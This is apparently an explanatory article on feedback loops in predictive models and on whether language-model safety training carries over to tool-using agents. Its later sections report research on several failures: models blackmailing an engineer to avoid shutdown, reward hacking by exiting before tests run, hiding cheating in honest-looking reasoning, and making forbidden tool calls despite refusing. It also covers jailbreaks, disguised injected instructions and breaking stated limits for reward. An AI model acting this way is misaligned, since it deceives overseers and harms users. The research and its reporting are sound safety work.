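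Each model was set to catch 90% of deaths. Even when doctors saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining reduced the model's specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged, from 44% to 27%, and its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. In the version published in 2023, the death model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

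Using one model can also distort the data for another. Preventing kidney injury prevents some later deaths, so using a model that predicts kidney injury reduced the specificity of a new model that predicts death by 8% to 15%. When two models ran at the same time, acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date, and each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

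Successful treatment may explain only part of the large drop after retraining. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and that 1% of those who would have survived died as a result. Such deaths are hard to predict from the records, so a model has to flag many more patients who look healthy to keep catching 90% of deaths. A hospital where low-risk patients still get proper attention might therefore see a smaller drop.

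Retraining can help when predictions don't change outcomes. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department records, so the model's predictions could not affect who was admitted. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893.

Real hospitals rarely know which of these cases they are in. In *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, one system's AUC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after the first six months, and another's fell from 0.80 to 0.75. We can't tell from those figures alone whether the models were getting worse or doctors were preventing the outcomes the models predicted.

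### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues gave these problems a common theory in 2020. They called a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in *Performative Prediction*. A video site that predicts you will like a video shows it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic app that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, which makes it busy.

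Here the model itself causes the distribution shift, whereas in the earlier examples something outside the model changed. In the theory, D(θ) denotes the data that the world produces once people use model θ. The model is "stable" if no other model would fit D(θ) better. It is "optimal" if it has the lowest error of all models when each is tested on the data it would produce.

The blood pressure example shows why these differ from being useful. Suppose that the more risk a model predicts, the harder doctors work to prevent it, so that

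actual risk = 40% − half the predicted risk.

When a model predicts a 40% risk, doctors respond and the actual risk is 20%. After the model is retrained to predict 20%, doctors relax and the actual risk rises to 30%. With further retraining, the actual risk goes to 25%, then 27.5%, and eventually settles at about 26.7%, where the model is stable because its prediction matches the outcome. But fewer patients became ill under the original model, even though its prediction was off by 20 percentage points.

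The retraining settles because doctors respond moderately to the predictions. If each extra point of predicted risk prevented more than one point of actual risk, the predictions would swing further with every round. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, for well-behaved error measures, retraining reaches a stable model if changes in the model shift the data little enough.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it. They also point out that a model can reduce its error either by learning more about the world as it is or by steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The ECMO model that predicts certain death and withholds the machine is an extreme case of steering, since it will hardly ever be wrong about those patients.

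Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions are always possible, in a precise statistical sense, however they affect the outcome. The paper also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. A hospital's aim is fewer sick patients, and accuracy is a poor substitute for that once doctors act on the predictions.

Chatbots have feedback loops too. Language models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on their own output, according to an editorial published with the study by Vaid and colleagues. But developers can keep text written before chatbots, while hospitals can't go back to treating patients as they did ten years ago just to get records unaffected by AI.

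### How delays amplify orders

In a supply chain, one company's decisions become the next company's data. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each handle 100 crates of beer a week and keep two weeks' supply in stock or on the way. Each assumes that the latest week's demand will continue.

One week, customers buy 110 crates. The shop replaces them and raises its two-week supply from 200 to 220, so it orders 130. The wholesaler takes this as a 30% rise in demand. It replaces the 130 crates and raises its own supply from 200 to 260, so it orders 190. The distributor then orders 370, and the factory makes 910. If customers buy 110 crates again the next week, the wholesaler has too much stock and orders only 70, and the distributor orders nothing.

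This is the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further they are from the customer. Longer delivery times make it worse because companies need to keep more on order. If each company had kept only one week's supply, the factory would have made 260 crates instead of 910.

Business schools have taught the effect since the 1960s with the Beer Game, in which each player runs one of the four companies and only the shop sees what customers buy. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that people tend to panic and hoard, and that the swings reliably appear. It gave the roles to language models with different depths of reasoning. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) instead varied how much risk the models were told to accept and whether they could see their supplier's stock.

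Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested reliability by running the same 25-week game 30 times with each model. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. With no special preparation, GPT-5 mini cut total costs by 33% and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cut them by 77%. The worst runs were much more expensive than the average:

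| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 |

Customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences came from the models. To confirm this, Long and colleagues held demand at four crates every week. Orders still varied between runs, slightly at the shop and much more at the factory, which they call the "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, because voting can remove random slips but these models kept making the same kinds of mistake, such as failing to count beer that was already on its way.

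Reinforcement learning in the simulated game did help, as the last row shows, when one shared model learned from the experience of all four companies. Training a separate model for each company on its own costs made orders only slightly steadier, and the extreme ones remained. The shared model's training also scored each decision by that company's own later costs, so the benefit seems to have come from pooling the companies' experience, which competing companies might refuse to do.

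A cap on spending is easier to arrange, and it reduced costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick by preventing panic orders. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and newer ones may make steadier decisions. They would still need testing over many runs, because a model can perform well on average and still occasionally place a ruinous order.

### What the remedies cost

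A randomised holdout is the most direct way to test whether a system helps. The operator randomly selects some patients, shops or fields to go without the system and compares their outcomes with the rest. Because the selection is random, a difference too large to be luck must be due to the system. A before-and-after comparison, like the one at RWJBarnabas Health, can't separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed over the same period.

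In hospitals, researchers usually have to randomise whole wards, because a doctor who has seen warnings for one patient may treat the next one differently. Patients on a ward share its staff and habits, much as fields share the weather, so randomising wards takes many more patients. Detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 patients per group if researchers could randomise individuals, but about 36,000 if each ward had 500 patients and just 1% of the variation in outcomes lay between wards. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a randomised trial typically takes at least a year, and the model may be out of date by the end.

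The harm from withholding warnings depends on how well the system works. In the blood pressure example, hiding the warnings for a random 5 of every 100 flagged patients would keep some of the training data free of their influence, but would lead to one extra case of low blood pressure. That may be acceptable while nobody knows whether the warnings help, but is hard to justify once they clearly do. Hospitals can avoid the problem by running a model silently before launch, as the readmission study did. This measures accuracy on data the model hasn't influenced, but doesn't show what happens once doctors act on its predictions.

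Shops can experiment much more cheaply. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) studies a seller that has only past sales data. If stock was always below a certain level, no amount of that data can show how much demand there was above it. A standard statistical correction for hidden demand stops improving after a few tens of observations. But with 50 observations, deliberately overstocking once reduced the worst-case loss from poor stock decisions by about 23.5%, and doing so five times reduced it by about 61%. Overstocking leaves some goods unsold, and the shop has to arrange unusual deliveries and find shelf space. The expense is minor for shampoo but larger for fresh fish.

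An early surrogate outcome shortens the wait. The fertiliser manufacturer could measure leaf nitrogen after six weeks instead of waiting for the grain. But a surrogate is another proxy, and a controller may learn to improve it without improving the harvest. Someone also has to track leaf nitrogen and yield through several harvests to find out whether leaf nitrogen reliably predicts the effect on yield, so only later trials are shorter.

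Hospitals can also use causal models, which estimate what would happen to a patient with and without a treatment. The radiotherapy model predicted only who would survive under the old policy of treating everyone. A causal model would have estimated how much each patient gained from treatment, which is what the hospital needed to know. The best data for this come from large randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers must assume they have measured everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look ill in ways the records don't capture, the drug will seem to do harm.

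A simpler measure is to record which predictions led someone to act. Vaid called for health systems to do this promptly, in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. But in the simulations, giving the model data on which patients had been affected, or leaving those patients out of the training data, only partly restored its performance. HealthDay (2023) reported that no method of updating worked in every situation.

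Simulators let a system make mistakes without hurting anyone, and they shorten the wait for results. The Fadhili controllers and the Beer Game ordering agents both learned in simulators. Engineers know the chemistry of gas treatment well enough to build a useful simulator, though it takes expert work and good plant data. It is much harder to simulate how doctors will react to a warning or shoppers to an empty shelf. Long and colleagues tested their agents in the same kind of simulated supply chain the agents had learned in, so the results don't show how they would cope with late lorries or a bankrupt supplier. A crop simulator can run a thousand seasons overnight, but checking that it predicts the effect of a new fertiliser plan still takes real harvests.

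## Does safety training in conversation hold when a language model acts?

The language models that played the Beer Game weren't asked to do anything wrong; they lost money because they repeatedly failed to account for beer that was already on its way. A company that gives a model real tools also needs to know whether it will refuse to falsify an inspection record, and whether it will leave a monitoring system running when switching it off would help it hit a target. Developers have mostly trained models in this restraint through conversation. The most direct tests of whether it carries over to action involve agents that use software tools, such as record searches and code editors.

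### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matching versions of harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available. The healthcare tools, for instance, could retrieve a patient's record or draft a medication plan. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or left a required approval blank.

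| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R did best mainly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Wording may also explain part of the gap, since the tool versions, unlike the chat versions, named particular tools.

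To find out why refusals failed to carry over, the researchers looked for a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. However, it did so mostly by stopping the model from using any tools, which would leave a maintenance agent unable to do its job.

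*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that were among the leading ones in February 2026, using mock tools, including some for drug trials and computer infrastructure. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided every forbidden call in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Again, much of the difference came from how often the models used tools. In runs with at least one tool call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A reminder to check authorisation first helped every model, and raised GPT-5.2's rate across all runs from 31% to 73%.

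In some runs, a model refused in its text but made the forbidden call anyway. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of its 266 refusals. But refusals were scored only from the model's final message, and for most tools any call to a sensitive data source was forbidden. A model that opened the records, saw what they were and declined to pass them on would therefore count as refusing and acting anyway. That is still a breach of privacy, but a less serious one than handing the records over.

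*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also found refusals alongside prohibited tool calls. It separates unsafe advice, blocked attempts to act, and actions that take effect. These distinctions matter more in a plant than in an office, because refusing to continue does not undo a physical action such as opening a valve.

### Asking a model what it would do

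Many safety tests consist of a short description of a situation and a question about what the model would do, and the model has no tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do, because the agent's situation is different.

A working agent receives different input from a model answering a questionnaire. The questionnaire might include the information that the model's company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, followed by a question about whether it will. An agent would come across the news in an email among routine messages, and nobody would point out the moral question. The agent also builds up a plan from many small actions that may each look harmless, while the questionnaire offers a short list of options.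 It sees the results of its actions and adapts to them over a long task. The software around it adds memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how the model processes the situation.

The same argument applies to training. RLHF usually compares short text answers to a short prompt, so it resembles a questionnaire more than the long tasks an agent carries out. Training on agent tasks should help, but customers connect models to software that the developer has never seen, such as a hospital's scheduling system.

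These are good reasons to expect that transfer could fail, but they don't establish how often it does, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary. Measuring the failure rate requires training a model in conversation and then observing how it acts.

### Models that learned to cheat at coding

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let models learn reward hacking on coding tasks. One trick was to make a program exit with a success code before the tests could check its work. The models then began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing coding tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

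The researchers next applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but in the worst case among tests where the models acted, 70% of it remained. More varied safety training worked better. So did telling the models during coding practice that the hacks were allowed, which cut the misalignment by 75% to 90%. The idea is that a model with permission to use a hack doesn't learn to associate it with being a rule-breaker.

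The model would have passed the chat tests even though it was still unsafe as an agent. A company could face the same problem if it trained a language model on its own inventory or maintenance targets and the scoring had a loophole.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for similar hidden failures in smaller experiments. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave more widely, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of good chat. Its answers to ordinary questions became almost entirely harmless. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. The gap was much larger when they trained the model on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its ordinary answers were then misaligned, compared with 22.3% of those in code form.

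None of these models had tools. They misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training that had made them misbehave. A simple explanation of the Anthropic result, then, may be that the models learned to cheat while working on code and later training corrected them mainly in chat. If so, the effect of safety training depends on how similar it is to the training that caused the bad behavior, and work with tools is just one setting where chat training may not be enough.

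In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a partial replication with four open models. The models readily learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. In one run, the small model Olmo 7B gave misaligned answers 65% of the time on a test about framing a colleague, but only 4% of the time on a test about disrupting a monitor. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, barely changed in the main comparison. The researchers also made the scoring stricter, because the original judges sometimes scored a small model's confusion as malice.

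The replication tested whether cheating spreads into other bad behaviour. It didn't add chat-style safety training afterwards, so it neither supports nor undermines the 70% figure. Other researchers have since trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of coding tasks with loopholes. These models cheated often but showed almost no other misalignment, even when they acted through tools.

Learning to cheat doesn't reliably turn a model against people in general, but an agent that marks a failed inspection as passed is dangerous even if it would never frame a colleague. Reading such an agent's reasoning may not expose the cheating. When Golechha and colleagues penalized models during training for moving too far from the original model, some kept cheating while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. The researchers compared only a few runs, so the cause is uncertain.

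### How Anthropic retrained Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a different failure. In a fictional scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that an engineer involved is having an affair. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that models from all the leading developers used the affair as blackmail, in up to 96% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

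The researchers mostly blame a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, since nearly all of the data was chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from text earlier in training, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea.

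The researchers first tried the obvious fix, which was to train the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI declined to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then had the model write the example responses with extra instructions to think about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. The AI made the same decision in both sets of examples, but it was more likely to explain its reasons in the second.

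The third approach used only conversations in which a user described a dilemma, such as a reasonable goal they could reach by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave advice. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
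|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios that resembled the test, and it did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. A small amount of good conversation fixed a problem in how the model behaved as an agent, which is evidence against the idea that chat training fails simply because it is chat.

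But most conversational training wouldn't have had this effect. When the researchers left out the final rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The content of the answers mattered far more than whether the model had tools. Training a model to advise users against hiding a problem from an inspector may teach it something it can use as an agent, probably much more than training it to refuse requests for bomb instructions would.

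Training a model on scenarios similar to a safety test can also make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail one and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from those, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

Adding tools that the model never needed helped a little. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises containing harmful requests, kept the user's words the same, and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the request. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these exercises improved behaviour on the tests faster than using the plain exercises alone. They call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in the detailed results, and the second description is safer to rely on. They also made the background instructions more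 varied, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

Another method used no dialogue and instead trained the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In a separate experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on exercises about avoiding harm. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes a study by Plaut in which agents also kept the effects of safety training after later training to be more helpful, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed from the one in chat.

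The Anthropic team doesn't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The methods filled a gap in what Claude had learned, whereas the models in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues had practised cheating. The results also come from one company's models and tests, and the scenarios were invented.

### Is safe behaviour harder to learn?

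Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that a small change in a task can often require a large change in safe behaviour, so examples of some tasks are a poor guide to safe behaviour in others. Suppose a drone has to fly to a point just beyond a no-fly zone. Moving that point two metres to the left hardly changes the direct route, but the safe route may switch from passing the zone on the right to passing it on the left.

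They prove a version of this for a simple kind of control problem, in which

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance.

One controller is the best when safety is ignored, and another is the best against the worst disturbances within a limit. For each, they ask how much the controller can change for a given change in the task. The largest such ratio is called a Lipschitz constant, and a higher one generally makes it harder to work out the right controller for a new task from old ones. The proof shows that the safe controller's constant is at least a certain multiple of the other's. If there is only one quantity to control, that multiple is

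1 ÷ (A × (2 + 4B² ÷ R)),

where A is positive and R is the cost of acting. With B and R both equal to 1, this comes to 1 ÷ 6A. If a tenth of any deviation remains after one step without control, A is 0.1 and the safe constant is at least 1.67 times as large. If A is 0.2, the multiple is 0.83, which doesn't guarantee that safety is harder.

The proof also requires A to be no more than about 0.41, whatever B and R are. This would exclude some physical plant, such as the heating in a hotel lobby. The lobby keeps most of its warmth from one five-minute adjustment to the next, so its A would be close to 1. In simulations, the safe constant was consistently larger even when the proof's conditions didn't hold, so the result may also hold above this limit.

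The researchers also trained student AI systems to copy teachers that either followed or ignored safety requirements. The errors below measure how far each student's outputs were from its teacher's, and the units differ between the two jobs.

| Job | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| | Avoids no-go areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
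| | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Handling customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The records agent, a very small language model, copied the safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its copying error rose by more than half with the safe teacher but barely rose with the unsafe one. Good results on familiar tasks were therefore a worse guide to new tasks when the teacher was safe, though a larger copying error doesn't necessarily mean more accidents.

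This explanation fits Anthropic's first attempt, in which thousands of examples of good behaviour lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. It fits the later result less well. The rate fell to 3% with the same kind of scenarios but better reasoning in the responses, which shouldn't have helped so much if the difficulty lay entirely in the tasks.

The two findings are compatible if explanations simplify the link between a task and the safe action. Slutzky and colleagues themselves suggest looking for ways to represent tasks that would do this. A principle such as not deceiving the people who oversee you applies in the same way in a warehouse, a laboratory and an email account. But an agent can't use it to work out how far to open a steam valve. The safe position depends on the pressure, the load and the state of the pipe, and the theory may apply fully in such cases.

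The theory and experiments are less helpful for the coding models because they concern student models that copy a safe teacher model. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead studied models that had learned to cheat by trial and error because cheating was rewarded.

### Does the text show who gave permission?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, offer another explanation. Instructions for making a poison are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them from the words. Deleting a user's account is harmless if an administrator has approved it and harmful if a stranger has slipped the request into a document. The command is identical in both cases. An action exceeds its authority unless

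authority used ⊆ authority granted,

meaning that the action uses no authority beyond what the user actually granted. An agent that uses access to a whole account when the user granted it one folder has gone too far, even if the user could have granted the whole account. If the model's input doesn't contain the second half of that comparison, no amount of training on the input can teach the model to make it.

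Li and Zhao cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. The trained model still obeyed a set of disguised instructions 78% of the time, including one that presented an account deletion as a quality check. The disguised instructions contained none of the words it had learned to associate with malicious instructions. Without the extra training, the model had refused the deletion. Li and Zhao conclude that developers can't train a model to act safely. They recommend that a separate program check each action against a list of permissions, and that the agent have only the access its task needs. The ten-point limit on the hotel valve's movement is a similar protection.

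Li and Zhao's argument doesn't explain the blackmail. The emails gave the models enough information to see that blackmail was wrong, and the models often acknowledged this in their reasoning before going ahead. The problem also responded to training, since the advice data nearly eliminated it. The same objection applies to the coding models, because exiting before the tests run is plainly cheating, whoever gave the order. The argument is stronger for everyday operational requests. If a technician on the night shift asks an agent to raise a pressure limit, the right answer may depend on a permit in another system.

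Stating an agent's limits in its prompt doesn't guarantee that it will respect them. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested this with tasks that spelled out limits, such as how many calls to an outside service the agent could make, but gave a higher score for breaking a limit than for any honest approach. Training a small language model on the score alone led it to do more real work on this task and also to break the limits more often. On one version, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking a rule, yet the trained model broke one and scored higher for it in 97.9% of attempts.

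Shen then changed the reward to

task score − 1 if the agent broke any rule.

On 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the evidence changed as they worked, agents completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% after training on the score alone. They did all the real work in both cases. So training can teach restraint, at least when the model can read the limits.

Such a penalty works only if, on average, it outweighs the gain from cheating. Shen's software caught every violation. If an auditor notices only 30% of violations, a penalty of 1 averages 0.3 per violation, so an agent that gains 0.4 by cheating still scores higher than one that doesn't cheat. A plant that wanted to train an agent this way would need very good records or a much larger penalty.

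The remaining failures, about one attempt in nine, are a good reason to also add a check outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira tried one that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. With ordinary instructions, it lowered the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The check protected the data, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

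Access controls may even give a model an excuse to attempt something it should refuse. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to go along with it. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt, but if they had been badly configured, Claude would have been relying on a safeguard that didn't work.

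### Sensors, physics and slow results

In nearly all of these tests, the agent's information is correct and the harm is done as soon as it acts. But if the greenhouse thermometer reads 2 °C low, an agent authorised to hold 22 °C would keep the plants at 24 °C. It would still pass every check that Li and Zhao propose for authority and honest instructions, because the grower authorised the target temperature and the agent reports honestly and uses only the controls it is allowed to use.

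The quadcopter experiment includes physical movement and gusts that push the aircraft off course, but its controller always receives the exact position, tilt and speed, so it never has to detect a faulty instrument. Some of Shen's tasks come a little closer to that problem, because an agent can rely on a test report that was valid for an earlier version of its work. But the software records which version each report belongs to, while a drifting thermometer has no similar record of when its readings stopped being accurate.

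Slow results would also make it harder to repeat what Anthropic did. Kutasov and colleagues regard trying many versions of the training data as one of the most important parts of their work, and they could do it because they could measure each version's blackmail rate soon after training. If the only test of a farming agent were the harvest, trying six versions one after another would take three to six years. Comparing them side by side in one season would be faster, but it would require many fields, and the season might not include the drought in which the versions would behave differently.

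## How safely do language models handle physical and operational tasks?

An agent can hurt someone by overlooking a hazard, even when the request is innocent, the instructions are honest and the agent has full permission. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put down a knife because a child is nearby. Laying the knife on the table would follow the instruction but leave the knife within the child's reach. Putting it in a drawer would be safer but would take two more steps, because the robot must open and close the drawer.

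Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help here, since the request itself is harmless. The speaker mentions the child, but the plan is safe only if the model connects the child with the knife.

The robot could also fail for other reasons. If it tries to put the knife into a closed drawer, it lacks competence. If it lays the knife on the table without considering the child, it lacks hazard awareness. If it recognises the danger but leaves the knife there anyway, to finish sooner or because someone told it to, the fault is in its motives. Better planning would fix only the first of these problems.

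### A test with hidden dangers

Zhang and colleagues built DESPITE, a benchmark with 12,279 such tasks, from collections of household tasks, a database of social norms and injury records from US emergency departments. A language model turned this material into robot tasks. People then reviewed every task that passed automatic checks and rejected about a third.

Each task gives the model under test a goal, a list of possible actions and the relevant facts, such as that the child is near the table. The danger rules stay hidden in a separate program. One of them might be

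knife placed on table, while child is near table → danger.

The program runs through the model's plan step by step and counts it as safe only if it reaches the goal without triggering any danger rule. The same plan always gets the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when another language model judges it.

Two of the scores matter most. Feasibility is the share of tasks for which the model's plan works, safely or not. Safety intention is the share for which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it works. To score a broken plan, the program treats each step as possible. For example, if the plan leaves out opening a drawer, the program opens it and continues.

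Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. Five were proprietary: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 18 were open models, namely DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with and without reasoning, seven Qwen models and nine Llama models. Here are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Feasibility | Safety intention | Plans that work and are safe |
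|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 99.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning | 99.3 | 56.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 50.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5 | 52.0 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, no reasoning | 51.4 | 46.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 41.4 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but 28.3% of its plans worked and were dangerous. (The paper's main text gives 28.7%, apparently because that figure includes the plans that didn't work.)

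Among the open models, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. A model ten times larger scored about 27 points higher on feasibility but only 4.5 points higher on safety intention. Three proprietary reasoning models scored 71% to 81% on safety intention. Reasoning alone can't explain their lead, because the open reasoning models stayed at 57% or below. The companies' published accounts of their training don't explain it either, because none of them describes training for this kind of safety.

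The paper only has scores for models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well notice more hazards.

### Why better planners can be more dangerous

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple product roughly predicts how often a model completes a task safely:

safe completion ≈ feasibility × safety intention.

A model can complete more tasks safely without getting much better at noticing danger. When DeepSeek's model reasoned before answering, its safe completions rose from 19.0% to 56.3%. Safety intention rose by only about 10 points, and most of the gain in safe completions came from plans that would previously have failed.

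The same change also increased dangerous plans that worked, from 32.4% without reasoning to 43.0% with it (the table's first column minus its last). This increase matters because a robot with a dangerous plan may never hurt anyone if it can't work out basic steps such as opening a drawer.

Multiplying the share of plans that work by safety intention predicts safe completion less impressively than the near-perfect statistical fit suggests. If nearly every plan works, safe completion has to be close to safety intention, and if almost none work, it has to be close to zero. The formula is really tested only between these extremes, where it overestimates safe completion. For Llama 3.1 405B, it predicts 27.3%, but the actual rate was 21.6%. One possible reason is that a safe plan typically needs an extra step, which adds another chance to make a mistake.

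The smallest models' scores are also a doubtful measure of awareness. The program skips any action that doesn't exist, so a garbled plan can avoid danger by accident. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the program in every case about whether the model had tried to avoid the danger. That is reassuring, but 50 plans is a small sample. The doubt doesn't apply to stronger planners such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced working plans for 93% of the tasks. About half of those plans were dangerous.

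Models had particular trouble with dangers that no sensor can detect. GPT-5 safely completed 87% of the tasks involving physical danger but only 64% of those involving privacy or social norms. In one example, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. Physical hazards are often simpler to avoid, for example by checking how salty a dish is before adding salt.

The researchers also added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, without changing the dangers. GPT-5 mini still found a working plan almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points. A real kitchen or hospital ward offers far more irrelevant options than the original tasks did.

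### Orders a hospital robot should refuse

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tests whether models obey harmful requests, whereas DESPITE tests whether they notice danger in harmless ones. Nakao and Takemoto put 72 models, released up to April 2026, in charge of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The 270 orders included pushing a patient out of bed, ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another's medicine.

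On average, the models' responses broke at least one principle of medical ethics 54.4% of the time, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones, and newer models were generally safer. Many hospitals can't easily send patient data to an outside company, so open models, which they can run themselves, are easier for them to use but often the least safe.

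Models tended to refuse orders to steal or vandalize more reliably than orders to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings. One order was to immediately increase the oxygen from a life support machine. A doctor might well give that order, and the wording doesn't show whether one did. Li and Zhao's account deletion example poses the same problem.

Medical training didn't reliably make models safer. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on medical material with the general models they came from. Only seven were safer than the originals, and the average improvement of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. Such training usually rewards a model for answering clinical questions well, which doesn't train it to refuse bad orders. The UltraMedical models did become safer, though, so answering clinical questions well can be compatible with refusing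 bad orders.

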